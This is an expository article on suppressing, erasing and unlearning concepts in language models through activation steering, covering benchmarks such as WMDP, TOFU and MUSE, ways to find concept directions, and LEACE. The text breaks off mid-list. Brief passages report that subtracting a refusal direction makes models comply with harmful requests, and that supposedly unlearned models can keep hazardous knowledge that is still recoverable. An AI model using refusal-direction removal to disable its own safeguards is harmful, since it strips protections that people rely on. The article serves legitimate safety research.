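# Erasing and unlearning concepts in language models by perturbing activations

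## What it means to suppress, erase or unlearn a concept

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it stops using something it learned, such as a person's biography, the text of a novel or laboratory know-how. The direct way is to remove the material from the training data and train again from the start, but this costs too much for a large model, so researchers look for ways to alter the existing one. One family of methods changes the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. A concept often corresponds to a direction among those numbers, and pushing them along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Refusal of harmful requests has such a direction, and pushing against it makes a model comply. Pushing against a subject can stop the model from answering questions about it. It is harder to say whether this has erased anything, partly because people use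 "erase", "forget" and "unlearn" for quite different outcomes.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small, an early and small model). That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small. Each layer reads the vector, along with those of earlier tokens, works out an update and adds it:

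$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + u_{\ell}$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the token's activation after layer $\ell$, and $u_{\ell}$ is what that layer adds. The running total is called the residual stream. Since layers only add to it, what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The model converts the activation after the last layer into a probability for every possible next token.

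The weights are numbers, set during training, that determine what each layer adds. They stay the same from one prompt to the next, while activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. A fact learned in training is therefore stored in the weights, though not as a separate entry like a row in a database, and shows up in the activations when a prompt calls for it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes knowledge as spread over many weights that also serve other knowledge, so changing one fact can disturb unrelated ones.

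Methods that act on activations mostly assume the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. If $v$ is the direction for a concept, the dot product $h \cdot v$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding or subtracting a multiple of $v$ changes that amount. Researchers usually estimate $v$ by comparing activations on texts with and without the concept. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one influential version combines three claims: contrasting pairs such as king and queen all differ along the same direction; a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, can measure the concept; and adding a vector can change it. The proof connecting these claims covers only the last layer before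 the output, whereas steering and unlearning usually act on earlier layers.

Some concepts are not represented as a single direction. Days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers that some models use in two-digit addition lie on a spiral. Whether a linear probe can find a concept also depends on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. The survey by Lee and colleagues also reports that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. This is a concern for privacy requests, because facts about private individuals mostly involve terms that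 rarely occur together.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reasonably argues that the claim that every concept is represented as a direction is almost certainly false, but that a direction approximates some concepts well over a useful range. Anyone relying on this approximation has to check it for their model, layer and concept. A failed linear probe is also weaker evidence than it seems that a concept isn't stored linearly, because storing a concept linearly and being able to read it out linearly are separate properties. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this distinction precise.

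### Three goals

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with twenty questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on the result. One of these authors is Carmen Montenegro, a novelist who writes mainly historical fiction. Suppose someone wants to remove her from such a model.

Suppression is the least demanding goal. It requires only that the model no longer answer "historical fiction" when asked for Montenegro's genre, even if it still stores that information. A refusal, a wrong genre and a string of nonsense would all qualify.

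Representation erasure means that no predictor in a stated class, such as all linear classifiers, can identify the right genre from the model's activations on a question about Montenegro. A claim of erasure has to name the class, because a more flexible predictor may succeed where every linear one fails.

Removal concerns the weights: they no longer store the fact, and nothing short of teaching it again will produce it.

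Shankar and colleagues use a similar scale of behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting, though their middle level requires only that the knowledge be weaker in the activations. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, make a single distinction, between removing the effect of training data from a model and suppressing content in its outputs. They add that removal does not guarantee suppression either. A model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still produce an image resembling Spiderman, because it generalises from its other training data.

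The reverse case, suppression without removal, causes most of the problems. Kaleem (2026) deliberately produced it in *Compared to What?* by teaching small models the birth cities of 108 invented people, drawn from twelve possible cities, and then training the models to stop giving the city for 48 of those people. In one version of GPT-2 Small, he froze everything below the last of the twelve layers, so the activations entering that layer were unchanged and still contained the cities. After this training, the model got only 14.6% of the 48 cities right, compared with 8.3% for random guessing, and kept 98% of the others.

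Kaleem then compared this model with one that had never learned the 48 people, using AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 means a score cannot separate two groups and 1.0 means it separates them perfectly. The AUROC was 0.55 for the models' answers and 1.00 for predictions read directly off the middle layers. The model answered as if it had forgotten the people, but its lower eleven layers had lost none of the information about them.

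Steering a model while it runs also leaves the unwanted content in the model, by design. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) presents GUARD-IT, which compares each incoming question with a stored collection of unwanted material and, when the two are close enough, rotates the activations away from the direction of that material. The paper states that the content stays in the weights, which never change, and that deleting the stored vectors restores the original model. Such a method can aim at suppression, or at representation erasure from the steered layer onwards, but it cannot achieve removal.

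Even when training changes the weights, a concept can be erased from a model's representations without being removed from the model. Kaleem applied representation misdirection to a second model, Qwen3-0.6B. This kind of fine-tuning pushes activations on the unwanted material towards a chosen target vector. Afterwards, linear probes decoded the cities no better than they did in a never-taught model. But brief fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people raised accuracy on the other half much more than it did in the never-taught model, so the unlearned model had kept something that the probes did not detect.

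### The forget set and the retrained reference

Nobody can confirm that a concept is gone by inspecting billions of weights, so removal is usually judged against a counterfactual, the model that would have resulted from training without the data to be forgotten. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $F$ is the part whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is the rest, on which behaviour should stay the same. The retrained reference is a model trained on $R$ alone. For the novelist Montenegro, $F$ holds her twenty question-answer pairs, $R$ holds the other 3,980, and the reference is the same base model fine-tuned on $R$. Because training is random, unlearning and retraining each produce a probability distribution over models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning as exact if the two distributions are the same, and approximate if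 the distance between them stays below a stated tolerance.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the retrained reference model may answer some forget-set questions correctly because it generalises from other data, and that an unlearned model should then do so too. An unlearned model that misses every such question has forgotten too much. For example, GPT-4 made up each author's name to fit a place of birth, a gender and a year, so a model that was never trained on text about Montenegro could still guess from her name that she is a woman from a Spanish-speaking country.

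A further difficulty arises when the target is a subject rather than a list of documents. Montenegro's twenty pairs contain all there is to know about her, so removing the examples is the same as removing the concept. But no one can list every text that taught a model virology. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the removal of given examples "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of the whole concept behind them. Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified forget set. Anyone who claims to have unlearned something therefore needs to state the goal and the reference used. Activation methods often target subjects, for which no retrained reference exists.

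People want unlearning for three main reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals demand the deletion of their personal data, although Bogen and colleagues note that how far this applies to trained models is still disputed. Authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their text. Developers and governments worry about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. These cases do not all require the same goal. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression adequate against verbatim copying, but ask for true forgetting where an attacker may have the model's weights and search for hazardous knowledge.

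### Benchmarks and how to read their scores

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the standard test for hazardous knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had specialists write four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is closely related to dangerous knowledge, so that the test itself reveals little that is dangerous. The first release had 4,157 questions. The current set, according to *TULIP* (2026), has 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Guessing gives a score of 25%, and unlearning is meant to bring a model's score to about that level. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model can still identify the right answers, because it could not otherwise avoid them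 so consistently.

Researchers pair WMDP with MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions on academic and professional subjects, to see what else a method has damaged. Turani and colleagues report that GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, which removed nearly 17 of the 18 points by which the model had beaten guessing. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. MMLU is a coarse check, however. Kale and Harris (2026) object in *ConceptGuard* that its questions do not match the hazardous ones, so it cannot show whether harmless uses of the same concepts survive. Because WMDP has no retrained reference, Yoon and colleagues class it as a test of suppression.

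TOFU, the source of Carmen Montenegro, does have one. Its forget sets cover 2, 10 or 20 of the 200 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). Its main score, forget quality, starts from a truth ratio for each forget-set question $q$:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

The denominator is the probability the model assigns to a paraphrase $\tilde{a}$ of the correct answer, and the numerator is the average probability it assigns to five wrong answers $\hat{a}_i$ in the same form. The exponents correct for length in tokens. For Montenegro, the paraphrase gives her primary genre as historical fiction, and one wrong answer replaces that with romance. A model that has learned about her assigns a higher probability to the paraphrase than to the wrong answers, so the ratio is small.

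Maini and colleagues compute this ratio for every forget-set question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference, and compare the two collections with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test statistic is the largest difference, over all values $r$, between the shares of the two collections that lie at or below $r$. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both collections came from the same distribution. A model passes when its forget quality is above 0.05, meaning that the test did not detect a significant difference between the unlearned model and the reference.

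The largest difference that passes the test depends on the number of questions. With $n$ questions, the limit is about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$, according to the formula Maini and colleagues give. The limit is 0.30 for two authors (40 questions) and 0.14 for ten authors (200 questions), so p-values from forget sets of different sizes are not comparable. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, GUARD-IT scored 0.77 on the two-author set and 0.0014 on the ten-author set. Turani and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the stricter test and partly to a harder task. GUARD-IT passes on the two-author set even though it leaves all of the knowledge in the weights, because forget quality depends only on output probabilities.

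A broken model that produces gibberish can also pass, since it may give right and wrong answers similar probabilities. TOFU therefore reports model utility alongside forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three each for retained authors, real authors and general facts, so it approaches zero if any of them does. None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the two-author set, and on larger sets the models with high forget quality were no longer usable.

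MUSE uses real text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built one forget set from BBC news articles and another from the Harry Potter novels, with other news articles and a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia as the retain sets. Two of its scores rest on word overlap. VerbMem measures how closely the model continues a passage from the forget set, and KnowMem how well it answers questions about the content. A third, PrivLeak, concerns whether an outsider could detect that the text had been in the training data. It takes the AUROC of an attack that tries to separate forget-set passages from passages the model never saw, and expresses it relative to the retrained reference:

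$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The target value is zero. A large negative value means that traces of the text remain. A large positive value means that the model assigns the text a lower probability than unseen text, which also reveals the deletion. The remaining criteria cover performance on the retain set, larger forget sets and repeated requests.

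VerbMem and KnowMem scores are also better judged against a retrained model than by how low they are. On the news data, the retrained model in the comparison by Turani and colleagues scored 20.8 on VerbMem and 33.1 on KnowMem, although it had never trained on the articles. GUARD-IT scored 19.9 on VerbMem, close to the retrained model, but only 0.7 on KnowMem, far below it.

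## Finding a concept's direction and pushing activations along it

Pushing activations away from a concept requires first finding the concept's direction. The usual procedure is to write prompts with and without the concept, record the model's activations on both sets at each layer, compute a direction from the two sets of activations, and then choose which layers to intervene at and how hard to push. The push itself is one line of arithmetic. Most of the trouble comes from the earlier choices, and a bad one can make it look as if the model has no direction for the concept.

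### Prompts and activations

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) starts from 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asks the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts open with an instruction that brings in the concept, for instance to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, and the other half omit it. The difference in activations between the halves should reflect the fear of marriage, but it will also reflect anything else that differs consistently between them. The added instruction makes the prompt longer and turns it into role-play, so the direction may also partly reflect prompt length and role-play.

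In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) control for such differences more tightly. They have a language model write a setting and then two stories from it, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. They collected 1,000 stories on each side for 1,036 pairs of concepts, across five languages and ten genres, for about $0.48 a pair. They treat the pair as the unit because the same concept gives different directions when contrasted with different opposites. In unlearning, a contrast between virology and cooking would probably yield a direction for scientific text in general, and pushing against it would affect chemistry too. A contrast between virology and the rest of biology should give a narrower direction. The prompts without the concept should therefore resemble what the model has to keep.

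Each prompt produces one activation per token at every layer, so researchers have to choose which to use. Scherbakov and colleagues average over all tokens of a story after the first 50. Others use a single token near the end of the prompt, and the choice of token can greatly affect how often steering succeeds. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared four tokens that close every prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model. They steered the model towards various concepts and had GPT-4o judge whether its answers showed them. Steering towards fears succeeded on 74.5% of questions when they used the token that opens the header of the model's turn, but on only 10.3% when they used the token that closes that header. Steering towards moods succeeded on 72.5% with the opening token and 99.0% with the closing one.

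Their remedy uses attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on earlier ones. At each layer they pick the token that attends most to the added instruction, assuming it carries most of the concept. They also found that including the instruction in a prompt does not always bring out the concept. For example, telling a model to be afraid of snakes changes its answer about its greatest fear, but may not change its answer about the colour of the sky. They therefore replaced the labels 0 and 1 with the amount of attention paid to the instruction, which raised their best method's score from 78.2% to 94.8%.

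### Four ways to compute the direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. At a given layer, let $\mu_1$ be the average activation on prompts with the concept and $\mu_0$ the average on prompts without it. Then

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

and dividing $v$ by its length gives a direction of length one.

A logistic probe instead estimates the probability that an activation contains the concept:

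$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-s)}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ that best fit the labels, and $w$ serves as the direction.

These two directions can differ a lot. Suppose the activations with and without a concept form two clouds of the same shape, each spreading about 10 units sideways and 1 unit up and down, with one centred 5 units to the right of the other and 2 units above it. The difference of means is $(5, 2)$, and moving by that amount carries one cloud onto the other. But both clouds are so wide that the sideways gap hardly helps to tell them apart. A probe would rely on the vertical gap, so its $w$ would point almost straight up, roughly along $(0.05, 2)$. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) make this point with a similar diagram in *Aggregate and conquer*. They consider it an open question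 why directions that detect a concept so often work for steering too.

To find a concept's direction with principal component analysis, researchers pair prompts with and without the concept, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and take the direction along which these differences are largest. This direction is nearly the same as the difference of means when most of the differences point the same way, but if something other than the concept varies more, the method gives the direction for that instead.

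The recursive feature machine, or RFM, is the most elaborate of the four. It begins with a flexible predictor $f$, which guesses the label of a new activation from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity of two activations depends on the difference $\Delta$ between them:

$$\text{similarity} = e^{-d/L}, \qquad d^2 = \Delta^{\top} M \Delta$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with it, and the matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts. At first $M$ treats all directions equally. After fitting $f$, the algorithm computes its gradient $g_i$ at each of the $n$ training activations, meaning the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction most, and combines them into a new matrix:

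$$M = \frac{g_1 g_1^{\top} + g_2 g_2^{\top} + \dots + g_n g_n^{\top}}{n}$$

It then fits $f$ again with this $M$, so that differences along influential directions count more, and repeats the cycle a few times. The concept direction is the top eigenvector of the final $M$, the direction that most influences the predictions. The method produces a single straight direction even though the predictor can follow a curved boundary. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so one has to orient it by checking that activations with the concept score higher. Without this check, one may strengthen a concept instead of weakening it.

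Beaglehole and colleagues introduced this use of the RFM and published their final paper in *Science* in February 2026. The early version needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the published experiments needed fewer than 500 examples and under a minute on one graphics processor to find a concept and steer towards it. The experiments covered 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* illustrates these with a fear of buttons, an expert on the Middle Ages, a boastful mood, a fondness for Kuala Lumpur and the persona of Ada Lovelace. Steering worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English. The researchers could not test it on closed commercial models.

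Davarmanesh and colleagues later ran all four methods on these 512 concepts with Llama-3.1-8B. The figures below are the average share of questions on which the steered answer showed the concept. They are from before the team changed the labels.

| Method | Same token at every layer | Token chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 42.1% | 74.4% |
| Principal components | 40.9% | 73.8% |
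| Logistic probe | 44.6% | 69.7% |
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The RFM comes first in both columns, but changing the token made far more difference than changing the method. The RFM also doesn't always rank first. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared difference of means, logistic probes and the RFM on eleven tasks and four models. At a fixed strength, the RFM was not the best method on any of the four models. On Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 65.1%, against 69.0% for the difference of means. The choice of method matters more for some concepts than others. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, principal components gave no valid translations and the RFM did best, while for translation between human languages every method worked about equally well. The difference of means is a sensible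 first choice because it needs no tuning, and a more complicated method is worth trying if it fails.

More examples may help more than a better algorithm. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a difference of means from only 8 stories on each side separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two such directions, computed from different stories, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories and exceeded 0.99 with 500.

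A rough direction may be enough to detect a concept, but accuracy matters a great deal when removing it. If two estimates of the direction have unrelated errors, their cosine similarity roughly equals the share of the concept's true component that projecting out either one would remove. A direction estimated from 8 stories would therefore leave more than half of that component in place, while one estimated from 128 stories would leave less than a tenth.

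### Layers and strength

Directions exist at every layer, but some are more useful than others. Scherbakov and colleagues pushed at one layer at a time in the middle third of each model and found that a broad range of layers worked. Davarmanesh and colleagues pushed at many layers at once. They ranked the layers by how often the chosen token's attention to the added instruction was significantly higher than chance would predict. On a sample of 25 concepts, steering worked better with the highest-ranked layers than with the lowest-ranked. But steering Llama-3.1-8B worked best with a push at every layer they considered, and steering a 70-billion-parameter model worked about as well with half of its layers as with most of them.

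Probe accuracy is a poor way to choose a layer. Hsu and colleagues projected activations onto a random direction and trained a linear classifier on the resulting number. At the best layer, the classifier detected concepts with 85 to 96% accuracy, depending on the model and the kind of random direction. Averaged over all layers, accuracy was about 67% for random directions and 93 to 97% for the RFM. So 90% probe accuracy at a single hand-picked layer is not very informative, and a random direction is a useful baseline.

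The strength of a push has no common scale. Davarmanesh and colleagues used values of 0.55 to 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 15 to 21 for Qwen2.5-32B. Scherbakov and colleagues make strengths comparable by multiplying them by the average length of the activations at the layer where the push is applied, so that 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation. A push at one layer persists in the residual stream, so the same strength has a larger effect when applied at thirty layers than at one.

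No single strength suits every prompt. Hsu and colleagues let it depend on the activation:

$$\tilde h = h + (c \cdot h + c_0)\, v$$

Here $v$ is the fixed direction for a layer, and the vector $c$ and the number $c_0$ are learned from ten prompts with suitable completions. With RFM directions, the variable strength raised average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B from 65.1% to 86.5%. It helped most on complex tasks. Averaged over the four models, steering towards step-by-step arithmetic improved from 42% to 76%, while steering towards positive sentiment, which a fixed strength already handled well, improved only from 86% to 87.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, learning $c$ and $c_0$ took 195 seconds, while searching for a good fixed strength took 3,910 seconds because the model had to write new answers, and a judge had to grade them, for every candidate value.

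When the steering strength is learned, successful steering is only weak evidence that $v$ represents the concept. Even random directions averaged 61 to 72% on the three larger models with learned strengths, compared with 24 to 36% at fixed strength.

### Four operations on an activation

Let $e$ be the activation at the chosen layer, $v$ a concept direction of length one, and $\alpha$ a positive strength. Addition strengthens the concept and subtraction weakens it:

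$$e' = e + \alpha v \qquad\qquad e' = e - \alpha v$$

Projection removes whatever component of the activation lies along $v$, and so needs no strength:

$$e' = e - (e \cdot v)\, v$$

The fourth operation uses a logistic probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$, and moves the activation just far enough for the probe to report a chosen probability $p$:

$$e' = e + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p) - b - w \cdot e}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

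The formula follows from the definition of the probe. The probe outputs $p$ when the score $w \cdot e' + b$ equals $\operatorname{logit}(p)$, so the shift $\delta = e' - e$ must satisfy $w \cdot \delta = \operatorname{logit}(p) - b - w \cdot e$. Any part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $w$ adds length without changing the score, so the shortest solution lies along $w$.

For example, an activation $e = (2, 1)$ and a probe with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$ give a score of $3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 1 - 5 = 5$. The probe's estimated probability that the concept is present is therefore $\sigma(5) = 0.993$. Lowering it to a target of $p = 0.01$, whose logit is $-4.595$, requires a multiplier of $(-4.595 + 5 - 10)/25 = -0.384$. The shift is $-0.384 \cdot (3, 4)$, or about $(-1.15, -1.54)$, which moves the activation to $(0.85, -0.54)$.

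For projection, the direction of length one is $v = (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component along it is $e \cdot v = 2$, and removing it gives $(2, 1) - 2 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. In this case, subtraction at strength 2 gives the same result. It no longer does so for other activations, as these probabilities from the same probe show:

| Activation | Before | After subtracting $2v$ | After projection | After the smallest shift to at most 0.01 |
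|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.007 | 0.007 (no shift needed) |
| $(2, 1)$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| $(4, 2)$ | 0.9999997 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

A fixed subtraction does too little where the concept is strong and needlessly pushes the activation a long way where the concept is absent. Projection brings the score to $b$ for all three activations. The resulting probability is low only because the bias here happens to be negative. If $b$ were 2, every activation would have a probability of 0.88 after projection and the probe would still detect the concept, so a zero component along $v$ does not always mean that the concept is absent.

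The smallest shift can also be used to add a concept. At $e = (0, 0)$, the probability is 0.007. Raising it to $p = 0.99$ requires a multiplier of $(4.595 + 5)/25 = 0.384$, which gives a shift of $(1.15, 1.54)$. This is exactly opposite to the shift that removed the concept from $(2, 1)$.

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use this kind of shift to keep a probe's output within a range that the user sets. They leave the activation alone if the output is already in range, and otherwise move it by the smallest amount that brings the output into range. They compute the shift anew at each layer they control, because a shift at an earlier layer may already have brought the output into range. They call this control rather than steering because the result is guaranteed, not just likely. The guarantee covers only the probe's output, and extending it to the text the model then writes requires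 much stricter assumptions about how activations determine that text.

### Switching French on and off

Language is a convenient test of pushing activations in both directions, because the effect is easy to see in the output. Experiments in 2024 applied the smallest shift to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts were everyday questions, such as how to plant flowers, in English and French. Probes distinguished the two languages with more than 98% accuracy at every layer except the first. When the shift lowered the probability of English to 0.05, the model answered an English question about making cookies mostly in French, although its first few words were still English. The opposite shift made it answer the French version entirely in English.

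In a second set of prompts, every question was in English and half included a request for a French answer. Pushing along the directions found from these prompts also changed the language both ways, though less cleanly. When pushed towards French, the model mixed the two languages, with English translations in brackets. When pushed towards English after a request for French, it wrote an English recipe but introduced it as a recipe "in French", so the request evidently still influenced the answer.

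The directions from the two sets of prompts had low cosine similarity, plausibly because one concerns the language the model is reading and the other the language it should write. Too few examples could also explain the low similarity, since directions from small samples are unstable. However, two directions that both came from requests about the answer's language, one from English questions and one from French questions, were fairly similar, which favours the first explanation. Either way, a model need not have a single "French direction", and removing one may leave another that works just as well.

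Steering also failed to create abilities that the model lacked. Probes detected Arabic very accurately even though the model could not write it well. Pushing activations towards Arabic produced scattered letters and broken text, and asking the model for Arabic outright worked little better. Steering could push a version fine-tuned on Arabic from Arabic into English, but pushing it into Arabic still produced repeated fragments.

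The trial most relevant to unlearning involved computer code. Pushing activations towards Python made the model answer a question about coffee with a program. Removing code was much harder. When a prompt explicitly asked for Python, a moderate push away from it left the code in place, and a stronger push removed the code but cut the answer short. When the prompt was worded more gently, the moderate push removed the code, but the code returned with the stronger push. All of these results come from a few example prompts, without success rates, so we can't tell how often these effects occur.

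### What reversing the sign does to knowledge

UC San Diego reports that weakening the concept of refusal makes models comply with harmful requests. Finding the direction for virology and subtracting it might likewise make a model lose its knowledge of virology, but the refusal result does not establish this.

Refusal is well suited to this kind of operation because a chat model can already both answer and decline, so the push only has to make one more likely than the other. Other behaviours also respond to subtraction. Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B prompts that an attack had altered to draw out harmful answers, and pushed its activations away from the directions for harmful behaviour that the attack had strengthened. The average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079. A random direction of the same strength lowered it to 0.377, so disturbing the model in almost any way would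 have produced about a third of the drop. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen directions lowered the score from 0.340 to 0.201, and random ones hardly changed it.

Knowledge of a subject consists of many separate facts, and a direction found by averaging does not contain them. Write the activation on the $i$-th question about the subject as

$$h_i = \mu_0 + v + f_i$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average activation on other questions, $v$ is the difference of means before scaling, and $f_i$ is whatever is particular to question $i$. The $f_i$ average to zero by definition, so computing $v$ cancels out everything that distinguishes one question about the subject from another. For the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro, $v$ would mark a question as being about her. Her genre and her birthplace, once the model has recalled them, would show up in the $f_i$. Subtracting $v$ leaves all of the $f_i$ untouched.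 Projection removes only the part of each that happens to lie along $v$, which is one dimension out of 768 in GPT-2 Small.

Subtraction does not even conceal the topic. If one subtracts the same vector from every activation at a layer, the differences between activations stay the same:

$$(h_i - \alpha v) - (h_j - \alpha v) = h_i - h_j$$

After subtraction at a fixed strength, a linear probe with an adjusted bias can still separate virology from other text exactly as well as before, so this subtraction can never achieve representation erasure at the layer where it acts. Projecting out the difference of means does better because it makes the average activations of the two kinds of text equal. Methods that provably erase a concept build on this projection.

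There is still reason to expect a single direction to affect many facts. If later layers use the marker for a subject to look up what the model knows about it, disturbing the marker early enough could block all of those facts together. An experiment by Beaglehole and colleagues gives this some support. They computed directions that distinguish Isaac Newton from Cam Newton, the American football player, and pushed Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards Cam Newton. The model then described a career in football when asked what Newton is known for, and said he was born in Atlanta when asked whether he was born in America. One direction per layer had replaced a set of facts, but had not deleted them. When pushed the other way, the model credited Cam Newton with writing the *Principia*. Less precise directions produced muddled answers. With one computed from principal components, the model described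 Newton as a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers.

As this example suggests, pushing activations away from one concept also pushes them towards another. When Scherbakov and colleagues pushed against hardiness, the model wrote that people born into poverty rarely escape it, rather than becoming neutral about hardship, because the researchers had chosen helplessness as the opposite of hardiness. Similarly, a model pushed away from virology may invent answers, which counts as suppression but could mislead a user. Pushing its activations on the subject towards refusal is a more direct way to make it decline such questions, and some methods use a refusal direction as a training target for this purpose.

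The success rates on the 512 concepts measure strengthening, so they provide little evidence about suppression. For each question, the evaluation counts the best result among several strengths, so one good answer is enough. Suppression, by contrast, fails if a single prompt still brings out the knowledge. With the improved labels, Davarmanesh and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to answer as a given kind of expert on 96.5% of questions, but this doesn't show how often subtracting the same directions would stop the model from using that expertise.

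## Erasing a concept from activations with a guarantee

Steering experiments can only estimate how often pushing activations away from a concept works. With representation erasure, we can prove that some classes of predictor cannot recover the concept from the edited activations. Linear predictors are the best understood class. The proof for them is short, and it also shows how much the guarantee does not cover.

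### Linear guardedness

Let $X$ be an activation and let the label $Z$ be 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Without seeing the activation, the best strategy is to guess the same probability every time, which is 0.3 if 30% of the texts are about virology. Activations linearly guard a concept if no linear predictor $w \cdot X + b$ achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) requires this for every convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss used to train logistic probes, and proves that this condition holds exactly when the average activation with the concept, $\mu_1$, equals the average without it, $\mu_0$.

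Suppose the two groups have the same average activation. Because the loss is convex, replacing a predictor's outputs on a group with their average doesn't increase its average loss on that group. For a linear predictor, this average is its output at the group's average activation, $w \cdot \mu_1 + b$ or $w \cdot \mu_0 + b$. These are equal, so guessing that constant for every input does at least as well as the linear predictor.

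Now suppose that the activations guard the concept. A logistic probe with $w = 0$ that always outputs the share $p$ of texts with the concept must then be optimal, so the gradient of its loss must be zero. With $\mu$ as the overall average activation, the gradient with respect to $w$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = p\mu - p\mu_1 = p(1-p)(\mu_0 - \mu_1)$$

and this is zero only if $\mu_0 = \mu_1$. If the averages differ, moving $w$ slightly towards $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ already beats the constant guess. Apart from its sign, the gradient is the covariance between activation and label, so linear guardedness is the same as zero covariance.

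### From repeated projection to LEACE

An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe, projects out its direction, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats until the probes fail. This can take many rounds. In the earlier example of two wide clouds, projecting out the probe's nearly vertical direction would leave the clouds' averages about 5 units apart horizontally.

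Belrose and colleagues used INLP to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the 768-dimensional activations of BERT, an early language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed only 17 dimensions in one step. LEACE makes the average activation the same for every part of speech, and the differences among 18 averages span at most 17 dimensions.

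For a yes-or-no concept, projecting out $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ would also make the averages equal. LEACE does so with the smallest possible change to the activations, in three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average $\mu$ and whiten the activations by multiplying them by $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. They then vary equally in every direction and have no correlations.
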